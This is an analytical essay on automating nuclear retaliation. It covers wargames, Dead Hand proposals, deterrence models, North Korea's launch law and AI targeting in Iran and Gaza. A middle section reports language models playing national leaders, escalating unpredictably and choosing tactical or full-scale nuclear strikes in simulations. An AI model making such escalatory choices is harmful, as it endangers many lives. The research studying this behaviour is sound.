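Leaders might automate despite these risks if they feared losing contact with their forces. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, tested how people respond to that fear in a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. The teams were randomly split into four groups. Teams in the first group learned that they had a cyber weapon that would probably cut off the enemy's ability to launch, those in the second learned that the enemy had such a weapon against them, those in the third learned both, and those in the fourth learned neither.

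In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising and took over a border region. No team used nuclear weapons, though a third put nuclear forces on alert. In the second, the neighbour invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike. 81% of the teams raised the alert and 9% used nuclear weapons.

| Team's situation | Used nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
|---|---|
| Had the cyber weapon, own command network secure | 21% |
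| Had the cyber weapon, own network vulnerable | 11% |
| Did not have the cyber weapon | 0% |

Vulnerability mostly made players more cautious, and the teams that felt they had an advantage took more risks. Many scholars had expected vulnerable teams to strike first, before they lost the ability to do so.

Many vulnerable teams protected their ability to retaliate by giving launch authority to lower commanders or to machines. One team planned to "emphasize dead hand orders" to its nuclear forces. Another told its commanders to retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command network. Under that order, a cyberattack could lead to a nuclear launch even though no nuclear weapon had exploded.

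The enemy would also have been likely to carry out such a cyberattack. In the second scenario, 82% of the teams with a cyber weapon and a secure network used the weapon, as did 92% of those with a weapon and a vulnerable network. Many considered a cyberattack less escalatory than an air strike. In a real crisis, one side might therefore cut the other's communications to prevent a launch, and the other might treat the loss as a reason to launch.

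The teams never played against each other, so the game didn't show how often this would happen. Schneider and colleagues also deliberately made the cyber weapon far more effective than a real one would probably be, and only 16% of the players described themselves as nuclear experts. The results are better evidence of what tempts people to automate than of how often governments would do it.

Based on the wargame, Schneider and colleagues also recommend a remedy that leaves people in charge, which is to build networks with fewer central hubs and more routes between them, so that an attacker can't be confident of cutting them. Schneider (2026) argues that highly centralised command networks can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation, while complex and entangled ones raise the risk of accidental use. Extra routes therefore help only if they don't make the network too complicated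 to understand.

### When both sides automate

Suppose that two rivals each have a system that launches after it registers nuclear explosions and loses contact with the leadership. If each system produces one false trigger per 1,000 years, the chance of at least one over 50 years is about 9.5%, compared with 4.9% if only one country has such a system. The consequences are also worse, because the first country's missiles cause real explosions that the second country's sensors register. The second system, working as designed, then launches too if it has lost contact with its leaders.

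The speed of the computers matters little in this example. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so the first country's leaders would have time to telephone and explain. Their call would help only if someone on the other side could still hold back the response.

Speed matters much more if the systems launch on warning. One country's computers could then fire back before anyone in either capital understood what had happened. Automated alerts might be dangerous for the same reason. If each side's software treats the other's higher readiness as a sign of attack, the two could drive each other to the highest level of alert in seconds. During the false alarm of June 1980, American officers had several minutes to notice that their sensors had detected nothing.

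This premise rests mainly on reasoning, because nobody has observed two automated nuclear systems facing each other. The nearest experiment offers slight evidence against the broader claim that facing an automated opponent makes people rash. In 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, ran crisis games for people with at least ten years of national security experience and varied what they knew about a rival's use of AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that the rival's level of AI had no observable effect on strategy. However, people were still making the decisions, so the games could not test what happens when machines respond to machines.

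### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have begun to study machine decisions directly by having large language models, the technology behind chatbots, play national leaders in simulations. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) found that all five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and that in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

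Nuclear use was far more common in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the King's College London study with the 95% figure mentioned earlier, which tested newer models. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played a copy of itself. Every turn, both sides assessed the crisis, predicted the other's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to full-scale nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced an action with a more extreme one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

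At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. The rates for individual models were lower, because the 95% includes games in which only one side used them.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | Full-scale nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
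| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column represents only three events. Gemini chose full-scale war once. In the other two, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and simulated accidents turned both into full-scale war. The game, like a fully automated launch system, had no step that could stop an accidental escalation before it was carried out.

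GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne can't entirely separate the two effects. Still, someone who had tested this model only without deadlines would have thought it cautious, and a real launch decision has a deadline. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

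Other experiments with models of about the same generation found much less nuclear use. Jensen and colleagues gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios written by international relations experts, each with five possible responses. The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers, but most of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended actual use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

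Part of this gap comes from counting games rather than individual decisions. An average game in Payne's study lasted almost 16 turns, so the two sides made about 31 decisions in total. If those decisions were independent, a 9% chance of nuclear use in each would lead to nuclear use in 95% of games. That 9% is still well above 1.9%, and the design of the games may explain much of the remaining difference.

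War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a small test with two AI players in a border dispute. The players avoided war when they could set their own goals, even after one received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the organisers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game led to nuclear use. The organisers ran each version only a few times and acknowledge that they can't tell whether escalation comes from a game's objectives or from the models.

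Details that should not matter can also change a model's decision. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear power in the last round of a game against an opponent that could not retaliate. Launching guaranteed victory, and the prompt did not mention civilians or ethics. When the two sides were evenly placed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of runs in either language. When Claude was already winning, it launched in 40% of English runs, but in 93% when the prompt also told it to do all its reasoning in English. Each version was run only 30 times, but differences this large are unlikely to be chance.

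A language model can answer the same question differently when only the order of the options changes. In the experiment by Jensen and colleagues, all five runs agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to write launch rules in advance. An engineer can read the rule in a conventional program but has to infer a language model's rule from tests, and a slightly different test may give a different result.

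### What these games can predict

None of these games shows how often an automated launch system would fire by mistake, because the organisers told the models what was happening and the models did not have to judge whether a sensor had registered a real attack. A launch system would also be more likely to use fixed conditions, as Dead Hand does, than to use a chatbot. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) quotes Payne as saying "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos".

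The games also can't show what people would do. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that a game played only by language models provides data about language models. They suspect the models escalate partly because of the text they were trained on. Public writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in order to deter others. Officials express more of their doubts in private, so models can't be trained on them.

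In the closest comparison with people, *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues gave 107 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China and had language models simulate the experts' teams. People and models agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the others. How aggressive the models were depended on whether they first had to simulate a discussion between the players. Since the game had no nuclear options, it can't show whether people or models would use nuclear weapons more readily.

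The 9% rate of nuclear use among human teams in the cyber wargame is not directly comparable with the 95% rate across games in Payne's study. The human teams made one decision in that scenario, faced no live opponent and did not have to win. A fair test would give people and models the same crisis, goals and number of turns.

The experiments are most useful for showing the limits of testing. If adding a deadline or a new instruction removes a model's restraint, good results in one set of simulations are weak evidence that it would behave well in a real crisis. Running the same model thousands of times would measure its tendencies more precisely but would not show whether its decisions were right.

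### Machines that do not panic, tire or go rogue

The best reply to the argument is that people are not very good safeguards. They panic, as the sailor on the Vincennes may have done, they tire, and they defer to machines. An officer with launch authority might also disobey. A machine would follow rules that experts had written in peacetime and reviewed for years, and those rules might be better than a frightened officer's judgement after ten minutes. The interviewer in ChinaTalk similarly said that it was not very reassuring to have a stressed person make the final decision instead of a computer.

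The reply mainly weakens the premise that nobody can stop the launch, because losing a person's veto matters less if the person would rarely have used it well. In the model, panic and fatigue lower c, while disobedience raises h. The reply also somewhat weakens the premise about rules, since a fixed rule can be an advantage in situations the designers foresaw. But false triggers would still occur, engineers would still lack data from a real nuclear war, and nobody could undo a launch. The absence of panic would not slow escalation either.

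Someone could make an automated system launch by changing its software or deceiving its sensors, even though the system can't go rogue in the way an officer can. Barrett notes that even a closed military network can be infected through a removable drive, as happened to classified American systems in 2008. People also write the launch rules, and they can make mistakes even when calm. A mistake in a rule affects every case that meets the rule's conditions, whereas two officers may judge the same alarm differently.

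Fear may also prevent a launch. Payne thinks that intense fear influenced how Kennedy and Khrushchev handled the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that AI models may not fully share the human taboo on nuclear weapons because they do not feel that fear. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy scholar quoted in Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* (2026), suggests that the problem may be more than a lack of fear, because AI models "may not understand 'stakes' as humans perceive them". Both explanations are speculative, but a simple sensor system would neither feel fear nor understand the stakes.

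A government worried that one person may panic or disobey can require a second person to agree to a launch. In the cyber wargame, one player reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive for pushing to use nuclear arsenal". If two people each independently stopped 90% of false triggers, and a launch needed both of them, only 1% of false triggers would lead to a launch. Two people with the same training and the same false information would stop fewer, but probably still more than one person would.

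The argument for automation is most persuasive when the alternative is a leader who would launch on warning. Barrett notes that Blair thought Dead Hand might be less dangerous than such a leader. If hurried leaders would launch wrongly once in 500 years on average, the risk of a wrongful launch over 50 years would be about 9.5%. Replacing this policy with the model's fully automated system would cut the risk to 4.9%. Adding an officer who could block a launch but not order one, and who stopped 90% of false triggers, would cut it to 0.5%.

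## The case for automatic retaliation and the credibility of threats

Governments keep nuclear weapons mainly to deter attacks, and deterrence works only if an adversary expects retaliation. Supporters of automatic retaliation argue that this expectation weakens when a launch depends on a person. A president may have too little time to give the order, or may decide against it.

### A president with six minutes

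The best-known American proposal is *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019), in which the nuclear deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argue that new weapons are reducing the time available to decide on a response. Soviet bombers in the 1950s needed hours to reach the United States, and ballistic missiles cut this to half an hour or less. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at around five times the speed of sound, could arrive six minutes after launch. Other cruise missiles avoid radar by flying low and taking indirect routes. An attacker could use them to destroy parts of the command network, and the president might then be unable to order a response.

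Lowther and McGiffin consider three remedies that don't involve automation:

- The United States could build forces that survive a first strike, for example by moving missiles around on roads and railways. Many Americans would still die in that strike, and it might kill the leadership.
- It could attack first when intelligence showed that an enemy was about to strike. They call this "antithetical to American values", but possibly better than the destruction of American society.
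- It could station missiles near an adversary's borders, so that both sides had equally little time and a reason to negotiate. This fails if one nuclear power, such as China, refuses to take part.

Their fourth option is a command system based on AI. The president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. The system would detect an attack, choose one of the approved responses and direct the forces. They caution that AI's "failures are numerous" and that a program can't learn nuclear war by repetition, the way one program learned the board game Go.

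Five years later, they developed the idea in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. Soon after an election, the president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster and show the president the chosen response that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to a response and authorise the launch itself. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary.

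This plan would let presidents think about the decision calmly. Lowther and McGiffin say that presidents currently don't take part in nuclear exercises and would have less than ten minutes to decide. But manual mode would already give presidents the benefit of thinking ahead, and exercises would give them much of that benefit without any new system.

In the automatic mode of Lowther and McGiffin's design, the president's only role is to approve rules in advance. This makes the system fully automated, although they maintain that it does not give AI the authority to decide. It would launch on warning, without a crew, and so would act on weaker evidence than Perimeter, which waited for signs of nuclear explosions.

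To limit false alarms, Lowther and McGiffin want several algorithms of different designs to agree before a warning goes forward, with a person stepping in if they disagree. If three algorithms each raised a false alarm in 1 of 100 ambiguous situations, and their errors were independent, all three would do so together once in a million. But if half of each algorithm's false alarms came from a misleading sensor signal that all three received, they would raise a false alarm together about once in 200. Requiring agreement would also hold up some warnings of real attacks. If each algorithm independently recognised 95% of attacks, all three would agree on only 86%, and a person would have to decide the other 14% in whatever time was left.

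Some of the new weapons give no reason to automate the decision. If a stealthy missile reaches its target undetected, nothing triggers the system, so a faster decision can't help. The six-minute figure also applies only to missiles fired from fairly close range, since a missile travelling at five times the speed of sound covers roughly 550 kilometres in that time. Such a missile might kill the president, but it could not destroy submarines far out at sea. Getting an order to them would be difficult, but a delayed presidential order or a sturdier network might solve that problem while keeping people in charge.

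The 2019 article drew quick objections. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) summed up the proposal as giving AI "control over the launch button", and *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) replied that an American dead hand should remain "a dead issue". Philip Reiner and Alexa Wehsener, whom Lowther and McGiffin quote in their later article, were less dismissive. They wanted a debate about the technical advantages and drawbacks of particular uses of AI, and thought that "that's crazy" and vague calls for an automated system both contributed little to it. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams are fairly optimistic about AI in nuclear forces, but they objected on moral grounds that accountable people must make the decision to use nuclear weapons.

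American policy has since moved further from the proposal. AI Frontiers notes that the defence authorisation act for 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. According to Shanahan, President Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in November 2024 that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. Only manual mode could comply with both.

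### Giving up the choice

The other argument for automation applies even if a president has plenty of time. Once an attack has happened, retaliating against a nuclear-armed enemy may only bring more destruction on one's own country. An adversary who expects the president to realize this may not believe a threat to retaliate. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, draw on the economist Thomas Schelling to explain how a leader can solve this problem by giving up the choice of whether to retaliate.

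The usual illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve. If the other driver sees this, they must swerve to avoid a crash. In the same way, a leader who hands the launch decision to a machine no longer has to persuade anyone that they are willing to do something suicidal. Schwartz and Horowitz quote the political scientist Dan Reiter, who writes that a computer "is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal".

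Schelling also described a weaker commitment, the "threat that leaves something to chance". If two climbers are roped together and one wants something from the other, a threat to jump is hard to believe because both would die. But a climber who moves closer to the edge makes an accident more likely, and the other may give in to end the danger. Governments can apply similar pressure without full automation by putting forces on alert or giving launch authority to junior officers.

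A simple model shows when a machine adds most to a threat. Suppose an adversary would gain B by crossing a red line and lose L if that led to a nuclear strike. The adversary has reason to hold back if the chance of a strike, r, is greater than B/L. Let h be the chance that a leader would order the strike, a the chance that an activated machine would launch, and q the adversary's estimate of the chance that such a machine exists and is switched on. Then

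r = qa + (1 − q)h

The figures below are invented. They are based on the assumptions that the machine would launch 95% of the time and that the adversary has 20 times as much to lose as to gain, so any chance of a retaliatory strike above 5% is enough to deter it.

| Threat | No belief in a machine (q = 0) | Slight belief (q = 5%) | Certainty (q = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To retaliate for a nuclear attack (h = 50%) | 50% | 52% | 95% |
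| To use nuclear weapons over a limited conventional clash (h = 2%) | 2% | 6.7% | 95% |

The threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack deters without a machine, even though the adversary thinks there is a 50% chance that the leader would do nothing. The threat over a conventional clash deters only if the adversary believes a machine might carry it out, but even a slight belief is enough. Automation therefore helps most with threats that people would have good reason not to carry out, including threats made to support aggression.

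Lowther and McGiffin could answer that the chance of retaliation under human control may be far below 50% if a decapitating strike kills everyone who could order it. In that case, a machine would make the threat to retaliate much more credible. This is the best argument for automatic retaliation, but it holds only if there is no better way to keep that chance high, such as protected command posts, several routes for sending an order, or more people with authority to give it.

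On this argument, the main merit of a semiautomatic system is also a weakness. An officer who can refuse to launch on a false alarm can also refuse after a real attack, and an adversary may count on that. The two kinds of refusal are hard to separate because the officer may not know whether the attack is real. Better evidence would give the officer less reason to hesitate after a real attack and more reason to refuse on a false alarm, but it would not help if the officer considered retaliation wrong in itself.

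An off switch creates a similar conflict. If the president can return the system to manual mode, an adversary may keep escalating, expecting the president to do so before the system launches. Removing the switch makes the commitment firmer, but then nobody can stop a launch caused by a fault.

### Convincing an adversary

If the adversary has never heard of the machine, q is zero, and the country that built it risks an accident without gaining any deterrence. Soviet secrecy about Perimeter had this drawback. Announcing the machine publicly doesn't fully solve the problem, because a government has an incentive to claim it has one even if it doesn't. In the example, a bluff that the adversary thinks has a 5% chance of being true would deter as well as a real machine that the adversary thinks is 5% likely to exist, without the risk of a computer launching by mistake.

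Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, think a government would find it very difficult to prove that it had an automatic retaliation system, since it would hardly show an enemy the source code and risk revealing a weakness. Adversaries would have to rely on spies, intercepted messages and what they knew about the leader. They might find the government's claim more plausible if the leader was losing a war, or was an autocrat known to distrust the armed forces. Advances in AI have also made it easier to believe that a country could build such a system.

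### The Estonia experiments

In three survey experiments, Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a threat more effective. They recruited 800 British citizens in September 2023, about 1,060 in February 2024 and 117 members of the UK parliament in October 2024.

Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In the non-automated version, Putin would make the final decision. In the automated version, Russian AI would launch if early-warning systems detected the missiles or aircraft. Participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order and, in the automated version, that the system was switched on.

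Each member of the public read only one of these versions. Because there were so few members of parliament, they read both, in random order. For the 2024 experiments, Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentences about whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, since a real system might include an override. This made the two threats more alike.

| Effect of automation | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | Members of parliament, 2024 |
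|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of a mistaken launch if NATO did not cross the line | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the 2023 sample, 20% of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9% of those who read about the other threat. Even so, between 42% and 47% supported crossing it. Among the members of parliament, a nine-point difference is only about ten people. In their 2026 article for War on the Rocks, Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest".

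Members of parliament put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39% whether a human or a computer would carry out the threat, yet they were more willing to back down when it was a computer. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians felt less sure of their estimate when they could not bargain with the decision-maker, and wanted to avoid the worst outcome. Alternatively, the politicians may have thought that voters would more easily forgive a retreat from an unprecedented threat. The experiment did not test either explanation. If the second is correct, automation gave the politicians an excuse to back down without making the threat more believable.

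The public's answers also raise a difficulty for the theory. A threat gives people a reason to comply only if complying makes them safer. In the 2023 sample, automation raised the perceived danger of crossing the line by about 12 points, but it also raised the perceived danger of a mistaken launch by about 13 points even if NATO stayed out. On these averages, giving in would have protected people no better against the automated threat than against the ordinary one. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that fear of an accident could itself make people back down, as with the climbers. That would be reasonable if Russia then switched the system off, but the threat included no such promise.

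A 2025 preprint gives more detail on a vaguer threat, which the journal version mostly leaves to an appendix. All participants first read a statement in which Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft but did not mention nuclear weapons. After reading it, 35% of the 2023 sample thought that crossing this line would probably lead to nuclear use, and 54% supported crossing it. After an explicit nuclear threat, automated or not, the figures were 56% and 45%. Among the members of parliament, support for crossing the line was 13.3 points lower after the automated threat than after the vague one. Because the vague threat always came first, the order could explain part of these changes.

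Explicit threats also provoked a backlash. In the preprint, Schwartz and Horowitz found that, compared with the vague warning, such threats made the public see Russia as more threatening, increased support for a significant rise in defence spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament. They had expected automation to worsen this backlash, but the journal version reports no significant difference between the automated and non-automated threats. They think opinions may already have been too hostile to worsen much. If so, a government already making an explicit nuclear threat would do little further damage to its standing with the foreign public by automating it.

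The experiments probably show the effect of automation under favourable conditions, because participants learned from their own side's intelligence that the system was real. The threat was also made to protect an invasion, and no participant had to decide whether to launch a nuclear first strike, so the experiments can't show whether the system Lowther and McGiffin want would deter one.

### North Korea's "automatic" strike

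North Korea is the only country whose published law promises something like automatic retaliation. On 8 September 2022, its parliament passed a law on nuclear forces that replaced one from 2013. The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through* quotes the text released by KCNA, the state news agency, which says that if an attack by hostile forces endangers the command and control system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately". Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* adds that the strike would follow an "operation plan decided in advance", and that Kim Jong Un otherwise keeps sole authority over nuclear weapons.

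North Korea revised its constitution in March 2026. South Korea released the text in May, and North Korea published it in November, according to *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim's expanded powers* (Reddy, 2026). *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (Institute for the Study of War, 2026) compares Article 89 with the 2023 wording. The article gives command of the nuclear forces to the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, Kim, and lets him delegate the authority to use them to the state nuclear command organisation, but it does not mention an automatic strike.

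Many news reports in May confused the two documents. For example, Financial Express' *What is North Korea’s new Constitution amendment on ‘automatic’ nuclear response* stated that the revised constitution required an automatic strike if Kim was killed, but the words it quoted came from Article 3 of the nuclear forces law. Article 3 of the constitution is about citizenship, according to Pyongyang Examiner's translation, *Constitution of the Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2026). Some reports also linked the change to the killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February 2026. The killing may have influenced the revision, but it can't explain the promise of an automatic strike, which was made more than three years earlier.

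It is also unclear how much the revision changed. The Institute for the Study of War considers it the first time North Korea has mentioned delegating nuclear authority. According to 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026), the revision very probably wrote existing plans into the constitution, since the 2022 law had already provided for a strike if the leadership came under attack. Both assessments can be right, because the law ordered a strike without specifying who would authorise it, and the constitution now names a body that can do so.

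In a law, "automatically" can mean that officers must act without waiting for another order, so the word does not show that a machine would launch the missiles. The quoted text mentions no sensors or software, and there is no public evidence that North Korea has connected any to its missiles. Ankit Panda, a specialist on North Korea's nuclear forces, read the 2022 wording as a sign that a senior official would authorise strikes if Kim was killed. The delegation clause supports that reading, since a machine that launched by itself would not need an organisation with delegated authority. On this evidence, the arrangement is semiautomatic at most, because people would carry out a binding order.

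Officers ordered to retaliate if Kim is killed might still disobey, never learn of his death or decide that surrender offered a better chance of survival. Andrei Lankov, a historian in Seoul quoted by Financial Express, expects them to obey because they would regard any foreign attack as a threat to their own existence. Kim also has to trust them with the authority to launch while he is alive. The Institute for the Study of War notes that this conflicts with his wish for absolute control, and it is unclear whether he would delegate. A leader who distrusts his officers might be tempted to rely on a machine instead.

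North Korea's condition for a strike is much vaguer than Perimeter's, because someone has to judge whether an attack has placed the command system "in danger". The law doesn't require a nuclear explosion, so a conventional strike could be enough. South Korea's plans include precision strikes on North Korean missile launchers and decision-making bodies. APLN's *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws*, by the South Korean scholar Jun Bong-geun, warns that the clause greatly increases the risk of nuclear use through accident or miscalculation. An officer who lost contact with Kim after a limited air raid would have to decide whether the law required a nuclear strike, even though Kim might still be alive in a bunker with a broken telephone line.

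## Whether AI advice gives people more time to decide or less

An officer who has lost contact with the leadership needs better information and more time to consider it, and supporters of AI decision aids expect them to provide both. If software detects a missile sooner and analyses the data faster, people have more time left for judgement. Critics predict that commanders will instead use the time saved to act sooner or more often, so that each person approves more decisions with less time for each.

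Both predictions can be right, because time can be short for different reasons. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) distinguish inherent from induced scarcity of time in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*. A missile's flight time is inherently short, and nobody in a warning centre can lengthen it. Induced scarcity comes from an organisation's choices, for example when commanders expect their staff to approve 100 targets a day. The wars in Iran and Gaza provide evidence about induced scarcity, but there is almost no public evidence about how AI affects missile warning.

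### Maven and the pace of targeting

US forces choose many of their targets with the Maven Smart System, a decision support system that the American data company Palantir built from a Pentagon project begun in 2017. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how the software combines satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map, and how computer vision models draw yellow boxes around possible targets. A user selects a target, compares the weapons that could hit it by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the strike and watches the result. Language models summarise documents and suggest courses of action.

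The best evidence for the optimistic prediction, that AI advice will give people more time to decide, comes from Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven. He said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Software that gathers the data could leave them far more time to think. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting without making judgement worse.

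Whether AI advice gives people more time to decide depends on how many analysts commanders keep. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. At face value, these figures give the smaller cell a hundredth of the working time per target, if it handles as many targets. Even if gathering data took no time, analysts would have only a third as much time to analyse each target. This is a rough calculation, because Cukor was not describing that particular cell and many of its 2,000 staff were in support roles. Still, an organisation could automate the tedious work and leave its analysts less time for judgement.

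Aircrews have benefited more clearly. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that, according to the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, AI cut the time threat intelligence takes to reach the cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A pilot who learns about an air defence battery 20 minutes sooner has more time to avoid it, without having to approve more decisions.

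The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, according to the White House, more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said AI tools helped leaders make decisions "faster than the enemy can react". Leaders therefore used at least part of the time saved to act faster, as the critics had predicted.

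These figures do not show how long anyone looked at each target. On the first day, forces hit a target every 86 seconds on average, but planners had chosen many of the targets before the war, and several people can review targets at once. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former US official Steven Feldstein calls the time available for review "exceedingly small" but gives no number. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

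It is also unclear how much the speed helped. O'Connor reports that by July Cooper had told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. The war was still going on in November. Fast strikes can matter a great deal on the first day, before an enemy moves its launchers, but they matter less against fixed targets such as buildings.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US officials have told several news organisations that American forces carried out the strike, but the administration has not publicly accepted responsibility. By late November the Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry.

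NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from more than two dozen current and former officials. They said the order for an overwhelming assault had shortened the time for finalising targets. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and the main US intelligence database still listed it as a military site. Builders had separated the school from the base by 2017. Some analysts noticed the changes in 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database.

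Accounts differ on how far AI was to blame. Bloomberg's sources said some staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that no evidence showed its software had failed. Semafor's sources in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. Semafor adds that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite photographs.

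These accounts are compatible, since the wrong entry was a human failure and misplaced trust in the software could have made people less likely to find it. Extra time helps a reviewer only if there is other evidence to consult. Reviewers would probably not have saved the school by spending another ten minutes on the same database entry, but they might have if they had spent that time on a recent photograph, which showed a football pitch and brightly painted walls.

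The United States largely created the lack of time in this case. It chose when to attack, and the Pentagon had cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90%. At Central Command, which ran the campaign, that team went from ten people to one, and no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the school. Laurie Blank, a former Pentagon lawyer, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit planned targets in an operation launched by choice "just isn't the same thing" as responding to an attack without time to plan.

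AI could also help catch such errors. Palantir has reportedly changed its software since the strike so that it re-examines the underlying intelligence and flags inconsistencies that reviewers may have missed. But there is little sign so far that armed forces have used AI to reduce civilian casualties. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis of early American experiments in Somalia, found no evidence that AI had reduced harm. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for features that would prevent such harm, and so don't get them.

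### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The dispute over review time is sharper in the case of Gaza. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Israeli forces used several AI tools to suggest targets, including Gospel for buildings and Lavender, which marked people as suspected militants. Much of what is publicly known comes from anonymous Israeli sources who spoke to the magazines +972 and Local Call. Amoroso and colleagues use these reports as their main example of created scarcity.

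According to the sources, automation increased the number of targets from 50 a year to 100 a day, about 730 times as many. Staff said they had no time to examine targets in depth and that superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked, mainly to confirm that the target was male. Lavender's reported error rate was about 10%. If that figure is right, the check was almost useless, because any man Lavender had marked by mistake would still pass it.

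Kahn and colleagues think the claim that operators had only seconds to decide was "likely incorrect". They cite later reporting by the Washington Post and argue that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept under their rules of engagement. The Israeli military has said its systems are only tools for analysts, who must check independently that a target is lawful.

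Neither side has published records that would settle the matter, such as logs of how long reviewers spent on each target and how often they refused. Both accounts could be partly true, since the 20-second figure may apply to only one unit or one stage of a longer process. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the main problem was the standard of evidence rather than lack of time, because a reviewer with an hour would still have approved weak cases if the rules allowed them.

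The reported pressure from superiors would matter even if reviews took longer than 20 seconds. Amoroso and colleagues point out that operators may be blamed if they override the machine and the decision goes wrong, but can blame the machine if they follow it. When commanders also reward output, careful checking becomes a risk to operators' careers.

### How AI could lengthen or shorten a missile warning

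A nuclear warning centre normally has one possible attack to assess, not hundreds of targets, so there is no queue for commanders to speed up. The effect of AI depends mainly on how long people take to check it. If W is the time between detection and the last moment for a response, a the time needed to assess the signal and v the time spent checking the software's assessment, the time left for the decision is

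D = W − a − v

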